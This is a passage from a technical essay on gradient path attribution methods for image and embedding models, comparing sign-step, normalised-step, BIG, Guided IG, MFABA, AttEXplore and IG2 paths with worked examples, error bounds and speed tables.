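| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Input after ten sign steps of 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | |
| Sign-step credits | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Integrated gradients divide up the score of 4, while the sign-step credits divide up the rise from 4 to 10 along the path. Dimension 2 lowers the score at the input, and it has a credit of 2 because the path removed it. Dimension 3 is absent from the input and has a credit of 1 because the path added it. If the input were (0, 5, 2), integrated gradients would give 0, −10 and 2, but the sign-step credits would still be 3, 2 and 1.

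The two methods disagree only because of the baseline. If integrated gradients use the endpoint of the sign path as their baseline, they give −3, −2 and −1, which are the sign path's credits with the signs reversed. A baseline of zero represents an absent input, while the endpoint is the point reached by following the signs of the model's gradients.

So the method measures *accumulated sensitivity*, which is how strongly the score responds to each dimension, added up over the inputs that the path visits. In the earlier forecast, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, sign steps give 90 percent of the credit to the second investment, although it accounts for less than a third of the forecast. This split is useful for deciding where to invest the next euro, but it is a poor explanation of where the forecast came from.

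For the photograph and its caption, accumulated sensitivity is useful for finding where small edits could change the match score. It can also assign credit to a black pixel, which integrated gradients from a black baseline cannot do. It does not show which parts of the photograph produced the score of 0.8.

Even for questions about fragility, the sign step is an unusual change because it moves every dimension in its most effective direction at once, whereas the effects of random disturbances mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2 percent of images altered by the sign method, compared with 17.9 percent for a network trained on sign-step images. A pixel's credit is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary camera noise would matter there.

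### Seven steps on a cosine

When the score is a cosine similarity, the gradient changes along the path. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) be the fixed embedding and x = (2, 1) the embedding to explain, with no encoder in between, and let the step size be 0.1.

| Step | x before the step | Cosine | Gradient | Credit, dimension 1 | Credit, dimension 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 0.8944 | (−0.089, 0.179) | 0.0089 | 0.0179 |
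| 2 | (1.9, 1.1) | 0.9201 | (−0.089, 0.154) | 0.0089 | 0.0154 |
| 3 | (1.8, 1.2) | 0.9430 | (−0.085, 0.128) | 0.0085 | 0.0128 |
| 4 | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.9626 | (−0.077, 0.101) | 0.0077 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | (1.6, 1.4) | 0.9783 | (−0.064, 0.073) | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |
| 6 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.9899 | (−0.047, 0.047) | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| 7 | (1.4, 1.6) | 0.9972 | (−0.027, 0.023) | 0.0027 | 0.0023 |
| End | (1.3, 1.7) | 0.99996 | | Total 0.048 | Total 0.071 |

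The credits sum to 0.1185, while the cosine actually rose by 0.1055; the excess comes from the size of the steps.

The first dimension has a positive attribution of 0.048 even though it shrank from 2 to 1.3, because its slope and displacement are both negative and their product is positive. Geometrically, the two dimensions of r are in the ratio 3 to 4, while those of x start at 2 to 1, so reducing the first dimension turns x towards r.

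This credit means only that the score was sensitive to the first dimension along the path. It doesn't show that the dimension supports the match or, even though the dimension shrank, that it counts against the match. Setting the first dimension to zero lowers the cosine from 0.894 to 0.8, so having some of it helps, but raising it from 2 to 3 also lowers the cosine, to 0.822.

An easy remedy is to save each dimension's net displacement next to its credit. Here the displacements are −0.7 and +0.7, so the reader can at least see that the path decreased one dimension and increased the other.

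### Sign steps and normalised steps

MFABA comes in two versions. The one that Zhu and colleagues call "smooth" uses sign steps. The "sharp" version divides the gradient by its ordinary length, the *L2 norm* ‖g‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes:

d = η · g / ‖g‖₂

This is the steepest step if the limit applies to the total length of the displacement instead of to each dimension. Its credits are

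gᵢdᵢ = η · gᵢ² / ‖g‖₂

and they sum to η‖g‖₂. They can't be negative either, so the sharp version hides opposing evidence too.

Normalised steps give pixels with weak gradients a smaller share of the credit than sign steps do. Zhu and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a gradient of 0.01 and another with 0.71. A sign step moves both equally, so the second pixel gets 71 times as much credit. A normalised step moves the second pixel 71 times as far, so it gets about 5,000 times as much. In the first step of the cosine example, the second dimension gets 67 percent of the credit with a sign step and 80 percent with a normalised one.

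Normalised steps thus give a map with more contrast, while sign steps change thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels by the same amount as the important ones. Those pixels receive little attribution themselves, but changing them alters the gradients of the other pixels at later steps.

In the MFABA experiments the choice made almost no difference. The table shows insertion scores, which rise as a method ranks the pixels better:

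| Classifier | Sign steps ("smooth") | Normalised steps ("sharp") | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 0.5368 | 0.5407 | 0.3215 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3211 | 0.3237 | 0.1467 |
| VGG16 | 0.2808 | 0.2856 | 0.0973 |

The sharp version also did slightly better on deletion scores. The small gaps are unsurprising because these tests use only the order of the pixels, and |gᵢ| and gᵢ² give the same order at any single point. The rankings can differ only because of the paths and the way credits from different steps combine. The choice matters much more to someone who uses the sizes of the credits, for example to say that one region accounts for 40 percent.

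It is worth checking which version a piece of software runs. The usage example on Zhu and colleagues' code page calls the sharp version. The two versions' step sizes aren't interchangeable. A sign step of 0.01 moves every pixel value by 0.01, whereas a normalised step of 0.01 has a total length of 0.01, so in an image with 150,528 dimensions each value typically moves by about 0.01/388, or 0.000026.

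The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the normalised step "Fast Gradient L2". It also lists "Fast Gradient L∞", which divides the gradient by its largest entry. This version moves only the most sensitive dimension by the full η and the others in proportion, so despite its name it is not the sign step.

### Is equal movement fair?

In ABE, Zhu and colleagues justify the sign step partly by appealing to "fairness", since it moves every feature by the same amount. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, more cautiously describes perturbing every dimension with equal strength as an assumption of the fast gradient sign method.

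The assumption is reasonable for pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store each value in 8 bits and lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should ignore changes smaller than that, and the limit is the same for every pixel.

The argument breaks down when dimensions have different units. Take the investment forecast again and change only the unit in which the model receives the second investment:

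| Unit of the second investment | Its weight | Its share, sign steps | Its share, integrated gradients from zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cents | 0.10 | 9% | 32% |
| Euros | 10 | 90% | 32% |
| Thousands of euros | 10,000 | 99.99% | 32% |

The forecast is identical in all three rows. With sign steps, the second investment's share of the attribution goes from almost none to almost all, because a step of the same numerical size is one cent in one row and a thousand euros in another. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because a change of unit that multiplies the slope by 100 also divides the distance from the baseline by 100.

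Giving each dimension its own step size ηᵢ solves this problem. The derivation works as before, and the credit becomes ηᵢ|gᵢ|. For a table of patient data, one could set ηᵢ to a fixed fraction of each variable's standard deviation. The choice of ηᵢ then makes explicit which changes count as equally large.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, abandon equal limits even for images. They let dimension i move by at most xᵢ/s, where s is a constant, because they argue that larger values are usually less sensitive to a given change. Steps in proportion to these limits would give the second investment 32 percent in any of the three units. However, a dimension with a value of zero can never move or receive credit, which brings back the problem of the black pixel. The result also depends on where the scale places zero,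 so a temperature would get different credits in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Clipping: use the actual displacement

Sign steps soon push some pixels out of the valid range. Attack software therefore *clips* the values, replacing any that are out of range with the nearest valid value, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. A clipped value has moved by less than η, so the formula η|gᵢ| overestimates its contribution.

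Suppose a pixel starts at 0.95 and has a constant gradient of 0.4, on a path of 20 steps of 0.01. It reaches 1 in five steps and stops, so it contributes 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the change in score. The formula would give it 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, four times as much. A pixel that is already white and has a positive gradient never moves, yet the formula would add to its attribution at every step. In a product photograph on a white background, this could affect most of the image.

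The correction is to clip first and then take the difference:

```
x_new = clip(x + eta * sign(g), 0, 1)
A = A + g * (x_new - x)
x = x_new
```

MFABA's pseudocode does this in effect, because it stores the points along the path and multiplies the gradients by the differences between them. The 2024 follow-up to AttEXplore writes the displacement in its attribution formula as α·sign(∇L), where α is the step size and L the loss, even though its update also includes a *projection*, which brings the input back within a distance ε of the original. Zhu and colleagues set α = ε/T, so T steps can't move any dimension by more than ε, and the projection never changes the input. Clipping to the valid pixel range can still change it, as can the projection if someone raises α without raising ε.

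With a limit on the total L2 distance, projection shrinks the whole displacement from the original input, so a dimension can move backwards, against its own gradient, and receive a negative credit. That credit is correct and should stay in the sum.

Using the actual displacement makes the credits add up correctly, but each credit then partly reflects how far the pixel could move within its range. A nearly white pixel whose gradient points upwards will get little credit, however sensitive the model is to it. Comparing each pixel's credit with its net displacement shows which low credits come from weak gradients and which from hitting the edge of the range.

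## Choosing where the path starts, how it moves and when it stops

With integrated gradients, the user picks both ends of the path and a straight line connects them. The direction of a sign step depends only on the gradient, so a path that starts at a chosen baseline generally does not reach the input being explained. For example, suppose the score is x₁ − x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 1). Sign steps from the baseline always raise the first dimension and lower the second, so the path comes closest to the input at (1, −1) and then moves away from it.

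The credits from this path would still add up to a score difference, but it would be the difference between the baseline and some point other than the input being explained. Most sign-step methods therefore start at that input and treat the endpoint as the baseline. The baseline then depends on the model's gradients and the stopping rule, so the user no longer chooses it directly.

### The minus sign

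Credits from such a path need their signs reversed before one can read them as shares of the original score. The attribution should run from the baseline to the input, which means walking the same path backwards. The gradients stay the same but every displacement reverses, so every credit changes sign. If a path lowers the similarity of a photograph and its caption from 0.8 to 0.3, the loop returns credits that sum to −0.5. Multiplying them by −1 turns them into shares of the 0.5 that the similarity lost.

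Papers are inconsistent about the sign of the credits. In MFABA, Zhu and colleagues derive a formula whose credits sum to the score at the end of the path minus the score at the start, but the pseudocode in their appendix puts a minus sign in front. In ABE, Zhu and colleagues prove completeness for a path from the baseline to the input, but their loop takes only the input, so it has to start there. The wrong sign reverses the ranking of pixels. You can check an implementation by summing its map and comparing the total with the score at the input minus the score at the endpoint.

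### BIG: a straight line to a nearby baseline

Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), described in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021), keeps the straight line and uses the model only to choose the baseline. The baseline is an *adversarial input*, a slightly altered copy of the image that the model labels differently. A *decision boundary*, where the model's answer switches from one class to another, lies between the image and this copy.

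```
for each attack (PGD, AutoPGD, CW):
    search near x for an input with a different label
b = the closest one found within the time budget
A = integrated gradients from b to x
```

The PGD attack takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back if it strays too far from the original input. Finding the closest boundary exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so Wang and colleagues run several attacks and keep the best result. The path runs from the baseline to the input, so the credits already have the usual sign.

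The argument for a nearby baseline comes from the geometry of ReLU networks. These networks divide the input space into regions and are linear within each one, so the gradient is constant there. An integral along a line adds up the gradients of the regions it crosses, each weighted by the length of line inside it. A line from a black image crosses many regions far from the photograph, which a line from a nearby boundary avoids. A short path should also be less prone to the "shadows" that Murphy and Shrestha found, where a distant bump in the function changes the attribution.

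BIG also avoids a problem with the baseline's colour. Ordinary integrated gradients gives a black dog little credit when the baseline is black. In examples from Wang and colleagues, the background received more credit whenever the baseline was the same colour as the dog.

On the other hand, the attack now determines how far each pixel is from the baseline. A pixel that the attack leaves unchanged gets no credit, even though another attack might have changed it. In MFABA, Zhu and colleagues also object that the straight line can pass through inputs with a lower loss than the original image. They consider such inputs misleading and show a heat map that looks cleaner without them. But dropping part of a path also drops the change in score along that part, so the remaining credits no longer sum to the full difference in score.

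Wang and colleagues attribute the logit of the predicted class, which can have any value at the boundary. The difference between the logits of the two classes that meet there would be a tidier choice because it is zero at the boundary, so its attributions would add up to nearly all of the predicted class's lead over the other.

### Guided IG: an adaptive path that still arrives

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, let the gradient choose the route but not the destination. Their method, Guided IG, starts at an ordinary baseline such as a black image:

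```
x = baseline
until x equals the explained input:
    g = gradient of the score at x
    S = the 10% of unfinished dimensions with the smallest |g|
    d = a move toward the input for dimensions in S, 0 for the rest
    A = A + g * d
    x = x + d
```

Each dimension can only move towards its value in the input, and it stops when it gets there. The path therefore stays inside the box that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners, and it always reaches the input. Its L1 length, the sum of the absolute changes in all dimensions, is the same as the straight line's. Its ordinary (L2) length can be greater, by a factor of up to √n for n dimensions.

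The method moves the least sensitive pixels first to reduce the noise that accumulates along a straight-line path. For one photograph, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the score hardly changed over the last 70 percent of the line, yet the gradients there remained large and pointed mostly away from the direction of travel. In principle these irrelevant gradients could cancel over the whole path, but they tend to be similar from one step to the next, so they add up to credit on irrelevant pixels. A path that moves pixels while their gradients are small accumulates less of this noise.

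Formally, Kapishnikov and colleagues want a path with the smallest sum of absolute credits, and the rule above is a greedy approximation. That sum is a questionable measure of noise. It can never be less than the change in score, and a path of small sign steps that climbs the attributed score always reaches that minimum, because its credits all have the same sign. Such a path can still give most of its credit to a noisy background, as in the earlier example with 145,000 background dimensions.

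An adaptive path can also reach inputs unlike any real image. To limit this, the user can set *anchors*, points on the straight line that the path must pass through. But adding anchors makes the result more like integrated gradients, and an anchor can land in the kind of region the method is meant to avoid.

Guided IG suits someone who has a specific baseline in mind, since it explains the difference from that baseline. It also has the baseline's faults, so black pixels, for example, get no credit when the baseline is black.

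### AGI and MFABA: walking to another label

In 2021 Pan, Li and Zhu introduced adversarial gradient integration (AGI), which also uses an adversarial input but follows the attack's curved path. The attack is *targeted*, meaning it takes steps that raise the model's output for a chosen wrong class until the model predicts that class.

Explaining why the model chose the true class requires computing the credits from the gradient of that class's output and using the wrong class only to steer the path. The credits can then have either sign. In AttEXplore, however, Zhu and colleagues restate AGI's formula with the wrong class's gradient for both the credits and the steps. Each credit is then minus the step size times the absolute slope of the wrong class's output. The map shows which pixels could make the image look more like the wrong class, rather than why the model chose the true one, so it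 is worth checking which gradient the code uses for the credits.

Targeted steps may pass through other classes before reaching the target. If the model's answer changes from "terrier" to "spaniel" and then to the target, "sofa", the last part of the path explains a change between two wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also object that the attack's path is usually very convoluted and may not end at a nearby boundary.

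MFABA drops the target. It raises the loss of the current label and stops as soon as the model gives any other label:

```
repeat at most 50 times:
    g = gradient of the loss at x
    x = x + eta * sign(g)        (store x and g)
    stop if the label has changed
```

The label usually changes within 3 to 10 steps, according to Zhu and colleagues. Each step needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, because the stored gradients are used for both the path and the credits. In their experiments, they cap the path at 50 steps so that it stops even if the label hasn't changed. When the path reaches that cap with the original label, the map explains only a loss of confidence, so one should save the final label with the map.

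The first boundary the path reaches may separate two very similar classes. A map for a terrier may then show why the model chose one breed over another but omit the features that identify the animal as a dog.

A path this short may also add little to a plain gradient map. At the experiments' step size of 0.01, three sign steps move each pixel by at most 0.03, so all the gradients are taken at nearly the same point. In the ABE comparison, MFABA's insertion scores on three convolutional networks were within 0.01 of those of a plain gradient map, although the original MFABA experiments had shown a much larger gap. If the score is flat around the input, a path that stays there will have the same saturation problem that path methods were meant to solve.

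### AttEXplore: steps that should work on other models too

AttEXplore takes its steps from *transferable* attacks, which are designed to produce one altered image that fools many different models. Each step follows the sign of a gradient averaged over altered copies of the current image, 20 in the standard settings. Zhu and colleagues make each copy by adding noise, converting the image into frequencies (coarse patterns and fine detail), multiplying the frequencies by random numbers and converting the result back into an image. The path has a fixed length, ten steps in their main experiments, and does not stop when the label changes.

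The reasoning is that training data mostly lies far from the decision boundaries, so the position of a boundary is partly accidental. A path that crosses it at an accidental weak spot would give little information about the class. Ideally one would vary the model's parameters and look for a crossing that persists, but that is impractical, so Zhu and colleagues vary the image instead. They justify this substitution with a linear model with weights (1, 2) and an input of (3, 4), whose output is 11. Setting either the first weight or the first input to zero lowers the output to 8.

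That equivalence is exact for a linear model, but a deep network uses the same weights in many places, and changing one pixel does not correspond to any simple change in them. Averaging over altered copies may also hide any fluke weak spot that the model relies on, which an auditor would want to see on the map. I expect AttEXplore to be better at finding features that many models share than the faults of one model.

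The follow-up, AttEXplore++, allows different step rules. Zhu and colleagues tried rules that resize or shift the image at random, add momentum from earlier steps, or replace the gradient with a small integrated gradient (MIG). No rule was best for every model. AttEXplore++ uses the rule that scored best on each model, which biases comparisons on those same scores in its favor. The 2025 toolkit ABE also lets users change the rule, and there too MIG and another recent rule, GRA, gave better insertion and deletion scores than basic sign steps.

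### IG2: walking towards a reference example

The paths so far move away from a label, but the path in *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) moves towards a *reference*, which is a real example from another class. The path changes the image being explained until the network's internal representation of it (the list of activations in the second-to-last layer) resembles that of the reference.

```
x = explained input
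repeat T times:
    p = gradient of the distance between the representations
        of x and the reference
    g = gradient of the class score at x
    d = -eta * p / |p|
    A = A - g * d
    x = x + d
```

The minus sign in the fourth line of the loop makes the credits sum to the score at the input minus the score at the endpoint. Substituting d gives the credit for one step:

η · gᵢ · pᵢ / |p|

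This product of two gradients gives the method its name. A pixel gets large credit only if it affects both the class score and the distance to the reference. The path follows a different function from the score being attributed, so credits can be positive or negative and can show opposing evidence.

The endpoint is an altered version of the explained image, which Zhuo and Ge call GradCF, rather than the reference itself. They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with a 5 as the input and a 3, 6 or 9 as the reference. Attribution along a straight line from the reference highlighted the upper right corner of the 5, where the pixels differ most. Removing that corner did not change the model's prediction, but filling in the areas that IG2 highlighted changed it to the reference's digit.

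Zhuo and Ge argue that GradCF stays close to real data, whereas the smallest adversarial change usually gives an unrealistic image. This seems optimistic, because an image can match a reference in one layer of a network without looking anything like it. They acknowledge that their procedure follows the same steps as an adversarial attack, except that it does not keep the result close to the input.

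### The example max(x₁, x₂ − 1)

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit of their path with the function y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1), the input (3, 3) and the reference (0, 0). On the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1. Integrated gradients therefore give x₁ the whole output of 3 and x₂ nothing.

Suppose IG2 uses the output itself as the representation. The path first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, where the two arguments of the maximum are equal. It then has to lower both, so it zigzags down to (0, 1), where the output is 0. The exact integral gives x₁ a credit of 2 and x₂ a credit of 1. This split is sensible because x₂ would keep the output at 2 if x₁ were zero. We get the same credits if we change x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 3 one at a time and average each input's effect on the output over the two possible orders.

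The example also shows a problem that Zhuo and Ge do not discuss. The path zigzags along the kink where the two arguments are equal, and the gradient jumps at every step. A loop that uses the gradient from the start of each step credits every move in full, although each pair of moves lowers the output by only the size of one step. The loop returns 3 and 2, which sum to 5 instead of 3. Smaller steps do not help, because the path crosses the kink more often.

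Guided IG has the opposite problem here. If it moves one dimension at a time from (0, 0), it always picks the dimension with zero slope, so it climbs along the same kink without assigning any credit. Only the last segment, from (2, 3) to (3, 3), adds credit, and the total is 1 instead of 3. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step, as MFABA does, largely fixes both sums. Errors this large may be rare in a real network, which has far more dimensions and kinks, but a path that follows the gradient can be drawn to kinks that a straight line would cross.

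### How much comes from the path and how much from the baseline

IG2 changes both the path and the baseline. Zhuo and Ge separated the two on wafer maps, which show the faulty chips on a silicon wafer and on which experts had marked the failure pattern. Agreement with the experts and insertion scores should be high, and deletion scores low:

| Path | Baseline | Agreement with experts (AUC) | Insertion | Deletion |
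| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Training examples | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.050 |
| Guided IG | Training examples | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.043 |
| Guided IG | GradCF | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| IG2 | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

On a straight line, replacing the black baseline image with GradCF raises agreement with experts by 0.113, and then switching to IG2's path adds only 0.004. For insertion, the baseline change adds 0.013 and the path change adds 0.056. On Guided IG's path, using training examples as baselines gives better agreement with the experts than using GradCF. The comparison covers one dataset and can't include IG2's path with a black baseline, because that path produces its own endpoint. Still, someone who mainly wants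 to locate the relevant region could compute GradCF once and draw a straight line to it.

Zhuo and Ge also replaced the Euclidean distance between representations with cosine similarity. On ImageNet this lowered agreement with human annotations by 0.055 and worsened the deletion score by 0.047, but it improved the insertion score by 0.018. The differences on the wafer maps and a set of text questions were smaller and also mixed. They conclude that Euclidean distance is not significantly better. This is convenient for models like CLIP, which already compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

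The reference has a larger effect. One example from Zhuo and Ge is a question asking what a Protestant revolt against the Pope was called. The model classified it as asking for an entity, and the attribution gave credit to "revolt" with almost all references from other classes. It also highlighted "name", but not when the reference was a question whose answer is a person or a place, since people and places also have names. On photographs, references from classes the model rated as likely gave more concentrated maps, which helped when a distracting object was present. References from unrelated classes covered the main object more completely but added noise.

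Zhuo and Ge deal with this by averaging over about ten references. For the photograph and its caption, choosing a reference deliberately may be more informative. For example, a similar photograph without a dog is a better reference than a random one for finding what the dog contributes to the match.

### When to stop if there is no label

BIG, AGI and MFABA all end the path when the label changes. The similarity between a photograph and a caption rises or falls gradually, with no change of label to end the path, so it needs a different stopping rule. Choosing that rule first requires deciding whether the path should raise or lower the similarity.

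Downhill steps weaken the match, so they end at a version of the photograph that fits the caption poorly. This is a reasonable baseline for explaining the score of 0.8. Uphill steps show what would improve the match, but they have at most 0.2 to distribute because a cosine can't exceed 1. The choice of direction makes little difference for the first few steps, because a sign step gives credits of size η|gᵢ| either way. The two maps differ only once the paths have reached places with different gradients.

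A *threshold* is the closest equivalent to a label change. The path stops when the similarity reaches a set value, such as the average similarity between this caption and unrelated photographs. The credits then explain the difference between this match and a chance one. With a list of alternative captions, the path can also stop when another caption scores higher, which turns the problem back into classification. Either way, the loop needs a cap on the number of steps in case the stopping condition is never met.

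The path can also stop at a *plateau*, when the score no longer improves. IG2 effectively does this: Zhuo and Ge run enough steps for the distance to level off on most inputs and report that the map hardly changes near that point. Their result does not apply to sign steps, which stay the same size however flat the score becomes.

The cosine example from the previous section shows the danger. After seven steps the path had reached (1.3, 1.7), where the cosine is almost exactly 1. The next step goes to (1.2, 1.8), which is slightly too far, and the one after that comes back. The path then alternates between these two points forever, and every step adds credit:

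| | Credit, dimension 1 | Credit, dimension 2 | Sum | Rise in cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 7 steps | 0.048 | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.106 |
| After 107 steps | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.327 | 0.106 |

The extra hundred steps don't improve the score, but they nearly triple the total and reverse the order of the two dimensions. With sign steps, a plateau rule should therefore stop the first time the score fails to improve for a sustained period, and discard the credits added since the best score.

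The simplest rule is a *distance limit*, a cap on how far any dimension may move, like the one in AttEXplore++. The maximum edit is then the same for every image, so the totals show which matches are more fragile. But the same limit may lower one similarity by 0.5 and another by 0.05, and the second map then explains very little of the score. A threshold has the opposite weakness, because it fixes the drop in similarity but not the number of steps, so one photograph may need four steps and another forty.

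A threshold with a distance cap seems the best default for explaining one match, but a distance limit alone is better for comparing the sensitivity of many matches. In both cases, the endpoint score should appear next to the map, because the credits have no clear meaning without it.

### What each path costs

Zhu and colleagues promote MFABA mainly for its speed. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, they reported 51.6 images per second, against 6.8 for integrated gradients, 0.37 for BIG and 0.28 for AGI. The abstract's "over 101 times faster" comes from a comparison with BIG on small images. On those images, MFABA was about 5.6 times as fast as integrated gradients. When Zhu and colleagues measured the methods again for ABE in 2025, MFABA was slower than integrated gradients on ResNet-50, at 8.8 images per second against 11.9.

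AttEXplore's reported speed differs even more between papers. The original paper by Zhu and colleagues reports 47.3 images per second for AttEXplore and 19.7 for integrated gradients. In the ABE measurements on ResNet-50, AttEXplore processed 0.12 images per second, about 100 times slower than integrated gradients.

These reversals arise partly because methods differ in how many gradients they need per image and how many rounds must run one after another. All the points on a straight line are known at the start, so a graphics processor can compute gradients at many of them at once. On an adaptive path, each point depends on the gradient at the previous one. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that Guided IG cannot run in parallel for a single input, though it can process several images at once.

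| Method | Gradients per image | Successive rounds | ABE: images per second, ResNet-50 | ABE: images per second, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient map | 1 | 1 | 24.76 | 32.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 30–200 | 1, if memory allows | 11.86 | 2.88 |
| MFABA | 3–10 | 3–10 | 8.83 | 8.09 |
| Guided IG | 1 per step | 1 per step | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| BIG | Attacks, then 30–200 | Attacks, then 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
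| AttEXplore | 200 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| AGI | 1 per attack step | 1 per attack step | 0.06 | 0.04 |

ABE does not give the batch sizes, step counts or hardware behind these figures, but they can be compared with the time for a plain gradient map, which needs only one gradient. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients took only 2.1 times as long. With dozens of points on the line, that is hardly possible unless the software processed the points together. MFABA took 2.8 times as long as a single gradient, which fits a path of about three successive steps.

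AttEXplore's speed in the table suggests that its gradients were computed without batching. Its standard settings, ten steps with 20 copies each, require 200 gradients per image. At 24.76 gradients per second, computing them one at a time takes 8.1 seconds, or 0.12 images per second, which is the speed in the table. The same calculation matches the reported speed on Inception-v3 and comes within a factor of two on the other three models. The original experiments probably processed the copies, or several images, together.

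The original MFABA figures come from a test in which each method processed as many images at once as it could. MFABA needs less memory, so it could use larger batches. When images already fill the processor, there is no spare capacity for running the points of a line in parallel, and the method that computes the fewest gradients is fastest. MFABA's 7.6-to-1 speed advantage is well within the range expected from its 3 to 10 steps, compared with 30 to 200 for a line. The same reasoning may explain why MFABA remained faster in ABE on the two transformers, by a factor of 2.0 on MaxViT-T and 2.8 on ViT-B/16.

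IG2 needs two gradients per step and about ten references, so Zhuo and Ge estimate that it computes roughly 20 times as many gradients as other path methods. Running the references in one batch saves some time. On an older graphics card, with equal step counts, IG2 took 108 seconds to explain an ImageNet image, compared with 37 for Guided IG and 8 for integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients may take no longer than a short sign path to explain a single photograph and caption, so speed is a poor reason to prefer one over the other in that case. The number of gradients does matter when explaining a million photographs, because it determines the total computation.

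## Setting the step size and the number of iterations

A sign-step loop has two settings, the step size η and the iteration count T. Their product is the path's *reach*, the furthest any one dimension can move. The reach limits how much the score can change, and so how much there is to explain. For a given reach, a smaller η brings the sum of the credits closer to that change.

Changing η alone changes both the step size and the length of the path. In the cosine example, seven steps of 0.1 raise the cosine by 0.1055, while the credits sum to 0.1185. With seven steps of 0.01, the credits sum to within 0.5 percent of the true rise, but that rise is only 0.018, about a sixth of the original, because the path stops after a tenth of the distance. A fair comparison needs seventy steps of 0.01 to cover the same distance.

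The reach also affects how the credit is split. When the credit is computed accurately, the first dimension gets 38 percent at a reach of 0.3 and 41 percent at a reach of 0.7. No choice of η will remove this difference, because the two runs explain different changes.

### How far off the sum can be

The loop credits each step using the gradient at its start. Expanding the score to second order gives the part that this leaves out:

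f(x + d) = f(x) + Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

Here Hᵢⱼ is a second derivative, the rate at which the slope in dimension i changes as dimension j moves, at some point between x and x + d. The loop adds up the gᵢdᵢ terms and ignores the rest. No dimension moves by more than η in a sign step, so the ignored part is at most ½η² Σᵢⱼ|Hᵢⱼ|. If M is the largest value of that sum of absolute second derivatives anywhere along the path, the total error after T steps is at most

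½ · T · η² · M = ½ · (ηT) · η · M

At a fixed reach, the bound is proportional to the step size η, so halving η and doubling the number of steps halves the bound. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) give the same rate in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* for a sum over evenly spaced points on a straight line, provided the gradient changes continuously. They contrast this with averaging over randomly drawn baselines, which takes four times as many samples to halve the error.

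In the cosine example, M is about 0.44, so the bound for seven steps of 0.1 is 0.0155. The actual error is 0.0129. The sum is too high because the cosine flattens as the path climbs, so each gradient overestimates the rise that follows it. The sum is too low where the score curves upwards, such as when the loss starts to climb from a very confident prediction.

In ABE, Zhu and colleagues prove completeness by writing the first-order expansion as an equality, which would make the credits add up exactly at any step size. That is true only for linear scores, so for a real network the proof depends on a condition they state elsewhere, that each displacement must be small.

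### Why input dimension matters

The change in score from one step is a sum of n terms, one per dimension, but the error is a sum over all n² pairs of dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 22.7 billion such pairs. If the second derivatives have random signs, most of the terms in the error cancel, and the error grows no faster with n than the change does. If the terms all have the same sign, the error as a share of the change grows in proportion to n.

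The second case is realistic. It occurs, for example, when the score is a probability that depends on the input only through a logit w·x. A sign step then moves every pixel in the direction that changes the logit most, so every pair of dimensions contributes to the error with the same sign.

A step of 0.01 is invisible in any single pixel but can still change the model's output a lot. With an average weight of 0.001, one such step on a 28 by 28 greyscale digit changes the logit by 0.008, and the probability is almost linear in the logit over that range. On the 224 by 224 colour image, the same step changes the logit by 1.5. In a two-class model that starts at a probability of 0.5, the first step's credits would then exceed the actual rise in probability by 18 percent, and the second step's by 66 percent.

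*Explaining Explanations* (2020) derives a similar dependence for integrated gradients on a one-layer network, where the error bound for the whole sum is the bound for a single feature multiplied by the number of features. It also shows that integrated gradients needs fewer points if the network's activation function is smoother than ReLU.

Step counts for integrated gradients are only a rough guide to the number of sign steps needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the score difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. With a black baseline and 100 steps, a white pixel moves by 0.01 per step, the same as in a typical sign step. But the score normally changes much less per step along the straight line, because not every pixel moves in its most effective direction.

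### Averaging the gradients at both ends

In MFABA, Zhu and colleagues put the missing second-order term back. Computing billions of second derivatives is out of the question, but the loop already has a good substitute. Moving by d changes each slope by roughly

gᵢ(x + d) − gᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼdⱼ

Putting this into the expansion gives the credit for dimension i:

gᵢ(x)·dᵢ + ½[gᵢ(x + d) − gᵢ(x)]·dᵢ = ½[gᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x + d)]·dᵢ

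So the correction amounts to averaging the gradients at the two ends of the step, which is the *trapezoid rule* of numerical integration. For a smooth score and a fixed reach, the remaining error is proportional to η², so halving the step size divides the error by four.

```
g = gradient of the score at x
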